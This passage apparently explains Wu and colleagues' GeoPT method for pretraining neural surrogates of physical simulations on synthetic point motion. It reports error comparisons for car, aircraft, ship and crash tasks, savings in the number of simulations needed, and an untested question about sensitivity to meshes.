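Suppose a point starts one unit above a flat roof. If it moves down by 0.6 units per step, its distances from the roof are 1, 0.4 and 0, because it stops at the roof. If it moves up at the same speed, the distances are 1, 1.6 and 2.2. The geometry-only target is the same in both cases, whereas GeoPT's target depends on how the motion and the shape interact.

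The points don't affect one another or flow around the object, so this motion isn't a fluid simulation and is very quick to compute. Each example took about 0.2 seconds on 80 processor cores, and all 1,346,300 examples took about three days.

To adapt the network to a real task, Wu and colleagues replace the random velocities with ones that describe the problem. For a car, every point gets a velocity in the direction of the wind. For a crash, the velocities point in the direction of impact and shrink with distance from the point of collision. The network then trains on about 100 solver results. The table shows the relative L2 errors for the smallest version of the network:

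| Task | No pretraining | Geometry only | GeoPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air around cars (DrivAerML) | 9.3% | 20.2% | 7.5% |
| Pressure on an airliner (NASA-CRM) | 10.0% | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| Forces on varied aircraft (AirCraft) | 11.0% | 19.9% | 9.0% |
| Water and air around ships (DTCHull) | 18.1% | 19.0% | 14.6% |
| Stress in a car crash (Car-Crash) | 19.8% | 22.5% | 17.7% |

Geometry-only pretraining raised the error in four of the five tasks and barely changed it in the fifth, while GeoPT lowered it in all five. The standard deviation over five training runs was at most 0.13 percentage points for both pretrained and unpretrained networks, so GeoPT's gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

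Pretraining on static geometry alone sometimes helped when there was very little data. With only 20 crash simulations, it reduced the error from 36.4% to 29.4%, while GeoPT reduced it to 26.0%. For most of these tasks, however, static geometry was a poor pretraining target.

Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit from pretraining on geometry alone to the absence of motion. After such training, Transolver put the regions in front of and behind a car in the same learned group, even though air behaves very differently in them. Training on real flows separated them. These observations come from images of a few groups, so they are only suggestive. A more direct test varied the number of synthetic steps. Pretraining brought no benefit with zero steps, which makes the target static again, but a large improvement with just one.

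The network also seems to learn what the velocity input means. When Wu and colleagues rotated that input up to 40 degrees away from the true wind or impact direction, accuracy fell, generally more at larger angles. Test conditions remain distinguishable under a constant offset, so a network that treated the velocity as an arbitrary label should have stayed accurate.

GeoPT also reduced the number of simulations needed. With 40 ship simulations, it was as accurate as an unpretrained network with 100. It needed 40% fewer simulations for DrivAerML, AirCraft and Car-Crash, and 20% fewer for NASA-CRM, where the shapes differ only in the angles of small flaps on the wings. The method also improved two transformers other than Transolver, including GNOT, on all five tasks.

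### Accuracy or tolerance of new meshes?

Wu and colleagues measured accuracy, data needs and training speed. They didn't compare the network's predictions on two meshes of the same object, so GeoPT's effect on sensitivity to representation is unknown. Running the network on full meshes after training on subsets changes the number of points, but not their relative density if the subsets are random.

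Either result is plausible. GeoPT's pretraining points don't come from a simulation mesh, so the network can't learn to use mesh density to predict the flow during pretraining. But the later training makes 200 passes through data on simulation meshes, which could teach it to do so. GeoPT is also built on Transolver, one of the networks that failed on uniform points around a car.

In one comparison, pretraining on an older version of ShapeNet, with inconsistent orientations and some incorrect surface directions, gave better results on most tasks than pretraining on a cleaned-up version. This is weak evidence that untidy pretraining data do little harm, because the older version also has about 40% more shapes in the relevant categories, and the extra variety may explain the difference.

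Repeating the uniform-point test with and without GeoPT would show whether pretraining makes the surrogate less sensitive to the mesh. If both networks' errors grew by the same factor, pretraining would have made the surrogate more accurate but no less sensitive. The test should also record the variation error, which can improve much more than accuracy, as it did in the radar experiment.
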